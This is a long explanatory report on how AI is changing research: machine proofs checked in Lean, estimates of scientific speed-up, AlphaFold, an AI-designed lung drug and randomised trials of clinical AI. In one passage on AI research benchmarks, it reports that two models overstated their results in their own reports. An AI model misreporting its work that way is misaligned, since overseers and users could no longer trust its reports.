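Of the methods that won games, learning from automatically checked results spread furthest. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it had trained its language model R1. The model attempts mathematics and coding problems, software checks the final answers, and training strengthens the reasoning behind the correct attempts. Unlike AlphaZero, R1 has no opponent and does not search ahead, but it can practise on a huge number of problems without a person marking them.

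Early in 2026, language models were still unreliable at research mathematics. In February, 11 mathematicians published First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions they had kept secret. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that public models produced confident proofs for all ten, but only two held up under expert review. OpenAI ran a stronger internal model and believed at least six of its proofs were probably right, though mathematicians soon found possible holes in one of the six. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that such proofs are hard to verify without experts.

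On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the output into 372 families of related results, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each family answers one problem, the success rate was about 9%. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that an average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive public service. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wanted the model released before he would believe this.

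Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts, and the other two depended on it. None of the three had a Lean proof. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts.

According to the release, about 42% of its main results have a computer-checked proof, a figure that Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) repeats. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who writes the blog Xena, estimates in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that around 45% of the papers have some Lean code. But for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. Without those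 cases, the share of papers whose main theorem a computer has checked could be as low as 35%.

Sutherland expects most of the remaining results to be correct or repairable, but expects some to contain serious errors. He has asked OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, because without them nobody outside the company can tell which kinds of problem the model is good at. The results also vary in importance. Buzzard looked at 30 in or near his field and considered seven relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

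Later that month, OpenAI's model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption in computer science about a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has n switches, each on or off, and a list of conditions that each mention three switches, such as "A is on, or B is off, or C is on". The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches satisfies every condition. Trying all of the settings takes 2^n attempts. Faster methods existed, but their running time still grew like c^n for some fixed number c above 1, and the hypothesis was that this was true of every method. The new algorithm's running time grows more slowly than c^n for every fixed c above 1, however close to 1. This result is about very large n, so the algorithm may not speed up any program in use today.

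The refutation came with a Lean proof. Anthropic also published its own refutation, using a core algorithm that an internal Claude model had found without human input. The result matters because researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the consequences extend to computational biology and databases.

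The Riemann hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Riemann's zeta function takes a complex number, which has a real and an imaginary part, and gives back another. Riemann conjectured in 1859 that the function equals zero only at the negative even whole numbers and at points whose real part is 1/2. The zeros with real part 1/2 control how far the count of prime numbers strays from the standard estimate.

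Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude and published the proof on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports that the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day. Alpöge had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks. By his own account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he steered the work towards combining two ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting, and Claude outpaced him near the end. A specialist and a model produced this proof together, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from single prompts.

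### What a cheap check makes possible

AlphaTensor's grid of zeros, AlphaEvolve's scoring programs and Lean all let software test a system's attempts, so the system can fail many times and still be useful. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in one attempt out of 1,000, and that its attempts are independent. In 3,000 attempts, it has a 95% chance of at least one success. If software can check the answers perfectly, it can discard the failures and keep the success, but otherwise somebody has to read 3,000 plausible proofs.

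The check also has to be very accurate. If 100 of every 100,000 attempts are right and the check wrongly accepts 1% of the bad ones, it will accept about 100 good answers and 999 bad ones, so only about 9% of the accepted answers are right. A test with that error rate would be welcome in medicine or economics, but it would be close to useless for this kind of search.

Lean checks proofs reliably. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Lean's kernel, a small piece of code, checks each step against basic logical rules. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. Several independent programs checked the Riemann proof.

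The weaker point is the statement of the theorem. As an example, Buzzard wrote a false two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem to look right. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for whole numbers when n is at least 3, but whole numbers in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A person who knows Lean can spot that quickly. Such an error would be much harder to spot in the recent computer-checked classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry, because its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest ones carefully. The Riemann proof did not have this problem, because people had already written the statement into Mathlib. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that the proof's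 statement matched Mathlib's.

Correct Lean code also doesn't guarantee that a paper's explanation is correct, because the two may not match. In September OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues later found that the Lean code did not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a correct solution, and OpenAI thinks its models may have produced two different proofs.

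Checking a proof also takes resources. Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he could not get it through the checker until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. These resources are still trivial compared with those needed for a laboratory experiment or a clinical trial.

### Research without an automatic check

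Most research has nothing like Lean. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested two models on AI research in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* The models had thousands of dollars to spend on experiments and had to invent a method of training AI systems as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the gain from the human method, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

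Training an AI system produces a score, so this research can be checked. But every attempt needs a training run, which costs money and takes time, and a small improvement may be luck. The models could make only a few attempts, compared with the thousands that a mathematical search allows, and no verifier stopped them from claiming too much.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two questions from unpublished research. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results. I would not infer a success rate from this, because there were only two questions and the judges already had their own answers in mind. It does suggest that the hard part is now choosing which experiments would answer the question, rather than running them.

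 Both tests also used models weaker than the ones behind the autumn's mathematics, which may explain part of the gap.

People who follow AI closely disagree about how far its success in mathematics will carry over to other fields. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate for AI safety, thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including AI research. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Epoch AI's result fits a position between the two. AI research can be tested, but the tests are slow and expensive, and the models made some progress on it without matching people.

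### Solving and understanding

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a declaration against AI companies' race to solve famous problems. Terence Tao, who signed it, posted it on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). The signatories accept that language models can now solve major problems, but object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight (quoted in The Straits Times, *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*). For more than a century, a proof of a great conjecture usually meant that somebody had understood something new, but a model can now supply the proof without anyone having done so.

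The signatories also worry that a flood of claims, true or false, makes it harder to check results, find the new methods in them and connect them with earlier work. Crónica's *Élite matemática mundial alerta choque entre la IA y los objetivos* (2026) notes that they do not reject AI and agree that it can speed up research.

Later events gave them some support. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Alpöge does not yet understand every argument in his own proof. The mathematician Brian Conrad criticised him for releasing it before he did. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, was "super excited" that somebody had settled the problem but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI.

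Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied to the medallists in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has changed before. Mathematicians came to accept symbolic calculation after geometric construction, then proofs that rely on computers, and then the original classification of finite simple groups, whose thousands of pages no one person can fully absorb. He argues that an AI's proof may take a whole community to interpret, and that this need not be a defect.

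His argument is strongest where people have time to interpret the results. Within days of OpenAI's release, researchers posted simpler proofs that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The Riemann proof is far longer, but Alpöge expects others to simplify it massively. A shorter version that specialists can follow would answer much of the medallists' complaint about that result.

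## Is science as a whole moving faster?

Most sciences lack the automatic checks that helped AI in mathematics. A solved problem or a published paper is only sometimes a useful discovery. The best evidence that science is moving faster would be faster practical gains, such as drugs that work, denser computer chips or higher crop yields. Those take years to appear, so most studies count papers, citations and patents instead.

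The number of papers is certainly growing. Researchers in mathematics, physics and computing post their work on the public website arXiv before other scientists have reviewed it. Submissions rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026 (Boboris 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*), so they roughly doubled in eight years and then again in two. RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?* gives 26,646 for September 2025, which means growth rose from 30% in the year to September 2025 to 51% in the following year.

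Boboris explains that there used to be a practical limit to how many papers one person could write, and that AI tools have made that limit unclear. On 1 October 2026 arXiv capped each author at two new submissions a month, as a stopgap. Submissions still reached a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). A few very prolific authors therefore can't explain most of the growth, although co-authors can get around the cap by taking turns to submit. RMF24 reports that Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who examined OpenAI's Lean proofs, finds it impossible to go through each day's new papers without AI tools to pick out the best.

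### Ideas are getting harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb divided the rate of progress in a field by its number of researchers. They estimated that number by dividing research spending by the pay of skilled workers.

Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but by 2014 each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The study also found declines in research productivity for crop yields and medicine. Across the American economy, research effort grew 23-fold from the 1930s while total factor productivity growth slowed, so progress per researcher fell about 41-fold, halving every 13 years.

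Science had therefore been producing more papers for decades without faster progress, long before chatbots could write them. AI would also have to make up for the decline in what each researcher achieves. At that pace of decline, a tool that doubled what every researcher achieved would offset about 13 years of it.

### Why one slow step matters so much

Suppose a research project has ten steps that take a month each, and AI makes nine of them ten times faster. Those nine now take 0.9 months and the tenth still takes one, so the project takes 1.9 months instead of ten, which is about 5.3 times faster. Even if the nine steps took no time, the project would still take a month, so it can't become more than ten times faster unless the last step speeds up too. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

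Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, extends the idea to research budgets. (This is Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University, not Bloom's co-author Charles Jones.) In his model, a laboratory can move money to where it helps most. If nine of the ten steps became free, it could spend ten times as much on the tenth. If that made the tenth step ten times faster, the ceiling on the overall speedup would rise from 10 times to 100 times. How much a bottleneck matters therefore depends on whether more money can speed it up. A laboratory can hire more technicians to clear a backlog of samples, but it can't finish a 52-week drug trial in less than 52 weeks.

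About a third of research spending in rich countries goes on things other than pay, such as equipment, materials and buildings. Jones calculates that if everything in that third became infinitely productive, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast. Removing that work makes research 1.5 times as fast, and spending the money saved on the remaining work multiplies the speed by 1.5 again. If AI could do only half of that third, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

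AI would have a much larger effect if it took over the work of researchers themselves. In the same model, infinitely capable AI could make progress at most 4 times as fast if it did a quarter of researchers' tasks, and at most 225 times as fast if it did 90% of them. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over roughly half. These figures depend on how strongly weak steps hold back strong ones, and Jones bases his estimate of that on an earlier study of research teams in hundreds of fields. That study compared people, and AI may combine with people differently. But Jones also notes that a computer can invert in a minute a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, and that his own field, economics, hasn't sped up by anything like that much.

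AI can increase the output of a slow step without speeding it up. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval. If AI chose candidates that all worked, the same number of trials would produce about ten times as many drugs, even if each trial took just as long. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, model this kind of gain by splitting research into asking questions, generating ideas, designing solutions and testing them. They multiply the productivity of the four stages, so doubling any one doubles the total. The slow step soon limits the gain if AI only saves time elsewhere, but if AI improves what reaches that step, the gain can continue until nearly everything succeeds.

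### Scientists who use AI

Hao, Xu and colleagues published the largest study of papers that use AI, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, in *Nature* in 2026. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers used AI methods, and human experts checked a sample. The model identified 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total.

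Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took an average of 7.3 years to lead a project, compared with 8.7 for the others. Teams that used AI were smaller, mainly because they had fewer junior members (about 2.0 instead of 2.9).

But papers that used AI covered a narrower range of topics. Hao and colleagues mapped papers as points in a mathematical space, with similar subjects close together. They then took samples of AI papers and of other papers, and measured how far the farthest paper in each sample was from the sample's centre. This distance was typically 4.63% shorter for AI papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that many groups were working on the same popular problem without building on each other's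 results. AI use was concentrated in areas with plenty of data.

Some of the publication gap may not be due to AI, because ambitious scientists in rich laboratories may adopt AI first and would publish more anyway. Hao and colleagues still found a gap when they compared people with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause. The narrowing is a difference between AI papers and other papers from the same time, so it doesn't show that science as a whole covers fewer topics than it did. AI papers were 0.75% of the total and could hardly have had that effect. Most of the AI in the data is older than chatbots, so the study provides little evidence about the tools behind the recent surge in submissions.

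### What AlphaFold changed

AlphaFold 2 gives a cleaner test because it does one well-defined job and its predictions became available suddenly, when DeepMind released hundreds of thousands of predicted protein structures in July 2021. Determining one structure by experiment can take months or years and cost about $100,000, so biologists would have had good reason to stop doing those experiments if the predictions were a full substitute.

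Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that biologists added structures to the Protein Data Bank at nearly the same rate after AlphaFold's release as before. More than 60% of the structures added near the end of the study period came from data collected after the release, so biologists weren't just finishing old projects. One reason to keep determining structures experimentally is that a protein changes shape when it binds to a drug or another protein, and AlphaFold usually predicts only its default shape. Hill and Stein also suggest that experts may prefer to continue the work they trained for.

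Biologists did use the predictions to help with experiments. The most common way to determine a protein's shape is to fire X-rays at a crystal of it and work back from the scattered pattern, which is easier with a similar shape as a starting guess. By the end of the period, AlphaFold supplied more than half of the starting guesses for proteins with no close relative of known shape, and about 10% for proteins with one.

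Hill and Stein tested whether AlphaFold affected other research by comparing two groups of proteins, 546,646 in total. About 8% already had an experimental structure before AlphaFold, so a prediction added little. For the rest, the prediction was new information. Basic research on the second group rose by 15 to 40% relative to the first. The design is good because a general boom in biology would increase research on both groups, but it can't distinguish extra research from research that moved from one group to the other. The percentage increase is also from a low starting point, since proteins with known structures had at least nine times as many papers each.

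Hill and Stein found no rise in drug research on the newly predicted proteins in the first three years, as measured by published experiments that test whether a potential drug binds to a protein. The estimates are noisy, and drug companies leave many such experiments unpublished. Still, many people had expected a rise, and the simplest explanation for its absence is that a protein's shape was only one of several things biologists needed to know before they could target it with a drug.

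In *AI in Science*, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) followed researchers instead of proteins and found a more favourable result. Researchers whose work built on AlphaFold 2 submitted 45 to 49% more experimental structures than comparable researchers, although they published only 2.5% more papers. If AlphaFold caused the whole difference, it would be hard to explain why Hill and Stein found a flat total. Active laboratories were probably also more likely to adopt AlphaFold, which could account for part of the difference.

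AlphaFold seems to have affected the range of research differently from the average effect that Hao and colleagues found. Hill and Stein found more work on neglected proteins, and Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, also concluded from the 2021 release that AI can redirect a field's attention. DeepMind had published predictions for nearly all known proteins, including those that few people studied. AI tools may narrow research when they need data that exists only for popular topics, and broaden it when they supply missing data.

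### How long a drug takes

Agrawal and colleagues quote DeepMind's Demis Hassabis as saying that AI might cut the design of a drug from years to months or even weeks. Drug companies would then test the drug on people in three phases. Phase 1 mainly checks safety in a small group, Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or existing treatment in a larger group.

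The most advanced example is rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine, a company that designs drugs with AI, used one AI system to choose a protein to target and another to design a molecule that blocks it. Its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, said the company needs 9 to 18 months to go from nothing to a candidate drug, "but after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic" (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*).

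In the Phase 2 trial, 71 patients in China took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that the amount of air patients could breathe out rose by 98.4 millilitres on average at the highest dose and fell by 20.3 on the placebo. This is encouraging, but each group had fewer than 20 people. Lung capacity is also an intermediate endpoint, a stand-in for how long and how well patients live. The investigators called for longer trials in larger and more varied groups, according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*.

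Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient had taken rentosertib in Phase 3, which will follow 320 patients for 52 weeks each. The table combines the company's plan, as Proffitt reports it, with the upper end of Zhavoronkov's range for the first stage. Everything in the table after September 2026 is a forecast.

| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| AI finds the target and designs the drug | end of 2019 to mid-2021 | 18 months |
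| Laboratory and animal tests, Phases 1 and 2 | mid-2021 to September 2026 | 63 months |
| Phase 3: enrolling patients | September 2026 to November 2028 | 26 months |
| Phase 3: last patients' treatment, then analysis | November 2028 to December 2029 | 13 months |
| Application and approval | December 2029 to September 2030 | 9 months |

The whole path takes almost 11 years, and the AI stage is about 14% of it. If that stage would otherwise have taken four years, AI shortened the path by about a fifth. Making that stage instantaneous would save another year and a half. Insilico could perhaps shorten enrolment by recruiting at more hospitals, but it could not shorten the year of treatment. A drug that AI designs today and that follows the same path would arrive in about 2036, just inside the window for Amodei's compressed century of biology.

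If AI finds drugs that work much better, as Amodei expects, trials will need fewer patients to show the effect. Better drugs should also fail less often, and there is some early evidence on that. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), Madura Jayatunga and colleagues report that 21 of the 24 AI-discovered drugs that had completed Phase 1 succeeded, or about 88%, compared with a historical rate of 40 to 65%. In Phase 2, 4 of 10 succeeded, about the usual rate. The review had no Phase 3 results.

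If the Phase 1 success rate rose from 50% to 85% and the later rates stayed the same, companies would get about 1.7 times as many approved drugs from the same number of candidates. But Phase 1 mostly shows that a drug is safe enough to continue, and AI may have done well by designing molecules with good chemical properties or by choosing well-understood targets. Phase 2 is where drugs most often fail because they don't work. The Phase 2 result covers only ten drugs and is consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 12% and 74%, so it doesn't show whether AI chooses better drugs.

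### Two results to treat with caution

In November 2023 DeepMind announced that GNoME, a neural network that predicts whether a crystal will be stable, had found 2.2 million new crystal structures. About 380,000 were stable enough to be worth trying to make. DeepMind equated this with nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge, one of the most direct claims that AI is speeding up science.

The materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list of predicted crystals in *Chemistry of Materials* in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were known structures with one element swapped for a similar one, and some contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures, which supports the predictions of stability. But researchers still have to test whether a stable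 crystal is useful, as they do with a candidate drug.

Developers of a robotic laboratory in Berkeley reported that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, but Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues reanalysed the data and concluded that none was new.

The other warning concerns *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), a working paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT. It described a company that gave an AI tool to 1,018 materials scientists in random order, and reported 44% more new materials, 39% more patent applications and 17% more product prototypes. Such a study would have been the best evidence in this section, because it randomised the order of access and followed discoveries towards products. Leading economists, including Acemoglu, praised it. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the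 findings and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. The 44% figure still appears in articles from the winter of 2024–25 and deserves no weight.

### The case for a large speed-up

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, argue that AI will speed up research by making it depend more on computers. The number of scientists can't grow much faster than the population for long, but laboratories can buy more computers as the economy grows. Faster research then makes the economy grow faster, which pays for more computers. In their model, the long-run growth rate of ideas is

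g = n × (b + c) / (1 − b − s)

where n is population growth, and b, c and s measure how strongly new ideas respond to equipment, scientists and existing knowledge. If b is 0.2, for example, 10% more equipment yields about 2% more new ideas. Besiroglu and colleagues illustrate the model with c = 0.4 and s = 0.5. With b at 0.05, ideas grow exactly as fast as the population. Raising b to 0.2 doubles their growth rate, permanently.

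They then estimated how much AI research depends on computing, using 151 image-recognition models from 2012 to 2021. They concluded that research using AI in this way would be about five times as equipment-heavy as American science is now. If all research became like that, productivity growth would be 1.7 to 2 times its average over the previous 70 years.

Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate is weakest where it extends results from image recognition to all research. An experiment in image recognition is a program that runs on a computer and returns a score, so more computers allow more experiments. Their main model also assumes that extra computing can make up for any shortage of scientists. They report that their results hold under other assumptions about this substitution, but Jones's estimates imply much stronger bottlenecks in most fields. AlphaFold brought a great deal of computing to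 structural biology, and the rate of experiments stayed the same. The estimate is more plausible for research done mostly on computers, such as software and chip design, than for drug research.

Agrawal and colleagues make a more modest case. They would call a rise in annual growth from 2% to 4% transformational, and they expect AI to help scientists search huge numbers of possible designs while people still supply judgement where data is scarce. That division of labour is already in doubt in mathematics, where most of OpenAI's October proofs reportedly came from single prompts. In biology, it still describes AlphaFold and rentosertib well, since AI proposed the structure or the molecule and people then had to find out whether it worked.

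## What happens when clinical AI is tested on real patients?

Researchers have run more randomised trials of AI in medicine than in most other kinds of work, so clinical care is a good place to see whether AI that scores well on tests also improves outcomes for patients.

### Accuracy on stored images

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and cause blindness if the damage isn't treated in time. In 2016 Varun Gulshan and colleagues at Google trained a neural network to detect this damage, using 128,175 photographs that eye doctors had graded. When they tested it on 9,963 new photographs, one setting caught 97.5% of real cases (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 93.4% of the other eyes (its specificity).

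In 2020 Scott McKinney and colleagues, mostly at Google, ran a similar test on mammograms, which are breast X-rays. They compared a neural network's readings of stored images from about 29,000 women in Britain and the United States with the radiologists' original decisions. On the American images, the network's false-alarm rate was 5.7 percentage points lower than the radiologists', and the share of cancers it missed was 9.4 points lower. On the British images, the differences were 1.2 and 2.7 points.

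Tests on stored images leave out much of what happens in a clinic. Gulshan's accuracy figures cover only photographs that were clear enough to grade. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) point out another problem with stored mammograms. If the AI flags an image that the radiologists had passed, the woman was not called back at the time, so nobody can be sure whether she had cancer. Tests on stored images also don't show how a nurse or doctor will respond to the software's answer.

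Emma Beede and colleagues at Google studied the company's AI system for detecting diabetic eye disease in 11 Thai clinics (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, 2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes and normally waited weeks for a specialist's opinion, while the system was supposed to answer within minutes. In the first six months, it rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade, partly because many clinics had no dark room to take them in. Patients with rejected photographs had to see a specialist on another day, even if the nurse could see nothing wrong, and some nurses discouraged people from taking part because of the extra journey. Each image also took a minute or more to upload. One clinic screened about 100 patients instead of 200 on a day when its internet connection failed for two hours.

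The network was probably still as accurate on good photographs, but the clinics could not always supply them. Other eye systems have done well in real use. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects diagnosis, describes a trial with 900 diabetic people in which a system worked without a specialist. Its sensitivity of 87.2% and specificity of 90.7% met the American regulator's targets, although both were lower than Google's network achieved on stored photographs.

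### Mammography screening

In 1998 American regulators approved an earlier generation of software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, and most screening clinics came to use it. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues compared about 496,000 mammograms that radiologists had read with such software and 130,000 read without it. The radiologists found about four cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way.

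Newer systems have done better. In the Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. With AI, according to Lund University, the software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and it marked suspicious findings for them. This reduced the number of readings by 44%, which helps because breast radiologists are scarce.

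The detection rates in the table come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025). The other figures come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), in which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues also counted interval cancers. These are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

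| Measure | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance to call AI-supported screening "non-inferior", meaning no worse by an amount that matters, if they could rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, and the 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) ran from 0.65 to 1.18, or from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. AI-supported screening therefore narrowly passed the test. The cancer news site ecancer presented the result as a 12% reduction, while an expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* correctly called that fall non-significant.

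The rise in detection is much more certain, but its value depends on which cancers the radiologists found. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared over the next two years. In total, doctors diagnosed about 8.0 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.8 without it, although random assignment should have made the groups almost equally likely to have cancer. All the extra cancers raise the sensitivity figure, whether or not finding them helped the women. Some would have shown up at a later screening, and finding them early may save lives. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily, a problem known as overdiagnosis.

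The expert panel thinks overdiagnosis is the less likely explanation because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive but had not reached the lymph nodes. The German study by Eisemann and colleagues gives more reason to worry about overdiagnosis. It covered 461,818 women at 12 screening sites, and radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI. After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. But 0.6 of the difference was ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, some of which would never spread. Invasive cancers rose only from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which could be chance. Some of the researchers work for Vara, the company that makes the software.

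In the German study, the software displayed an alert when a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious. This happened 2,233 times. The radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts, and 204 women turned out to have cancer. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in mammograms that the AI had labelled normal. Eisemann and colleagues calculate that detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI if nobody had read the mammograms labelled normal, but that figure needs to be tested directly before health services rely on it.

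### Intermediate endpoints

Cancers found, interval cancers and sensitivity are all intermediate endpoints, as lung capacity was in the rentosertib trial. Interval cancers come closest to an outcome that matters to patients, because screening was supposed to catch them. Sánchez notes that none of the MASAI analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

An intermediate endpoint can improve while patients do worse. In the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 63 of 755 patients given one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. Finding more breast cancers is very unlikely to do harm on that scale, since early treatment saves lives, but the size of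 the benefit is unknown.

The evidence for AI in colonoscopy has the same gap. A doctor passes a camera through the bowel and removes adenomas, growths that sometimes turn into cancer, while software marks possible adenomas on the screen. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. In another trial, with 1,058 patients, the figures were 29.1% and 20.3%. The gain in the 685-patient trial came mostly from adenomas smaller than 10 millimetres, which are the least likely to become cancer, so the software probably prevents fewer cancers than the rise in detection suggests. Neither trial counted cancers or deaths.

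Speed of treatment is another intermediate endpoint. In four American stroke centres, software that spots a blocked brain artery on a scan and alerts the team helped doctors start removing the clot about 11 minutes sooner. Brain cells die quickly during a stroke, so the earlier start plausibly helps patients. But only 243 patients had the procedure, too few to show whether they recovered better.

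### Over-reliance and loss of skill

Doctors sometimes follow software when it is wrong, which researchers call automation bias. Sánchez describes an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 46% for very experienced radiologists. The experiment is good evidence that the effect exists but poor evidence of its size in hospitals, because real systems make far fewer mistakes and no patient depended on the answers.

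Clinicians can also be misled when AI fails to flag a cancer. Ten British screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% alone and 39% with AI. If a system missed one cancer in ten and had this effect on its users, those misses would lower overall detection by 3.2 percentage points. Detection of the other cancers would have to rise by about 3.6 points to offset this. In MASAI, overall sensitivity rose by 6.7 points, which already includes any harm from misplaced trust because the radiologists used the software throughout.

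Training does not seem to stop physicians from being misled by wrong AI advice. In a trial with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, those who received deliberately wrong suggestions from a language model reasoned less accurately than those who received sound ones. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped somewhat. In another experiment, the same wrong advice misled physicians about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI.

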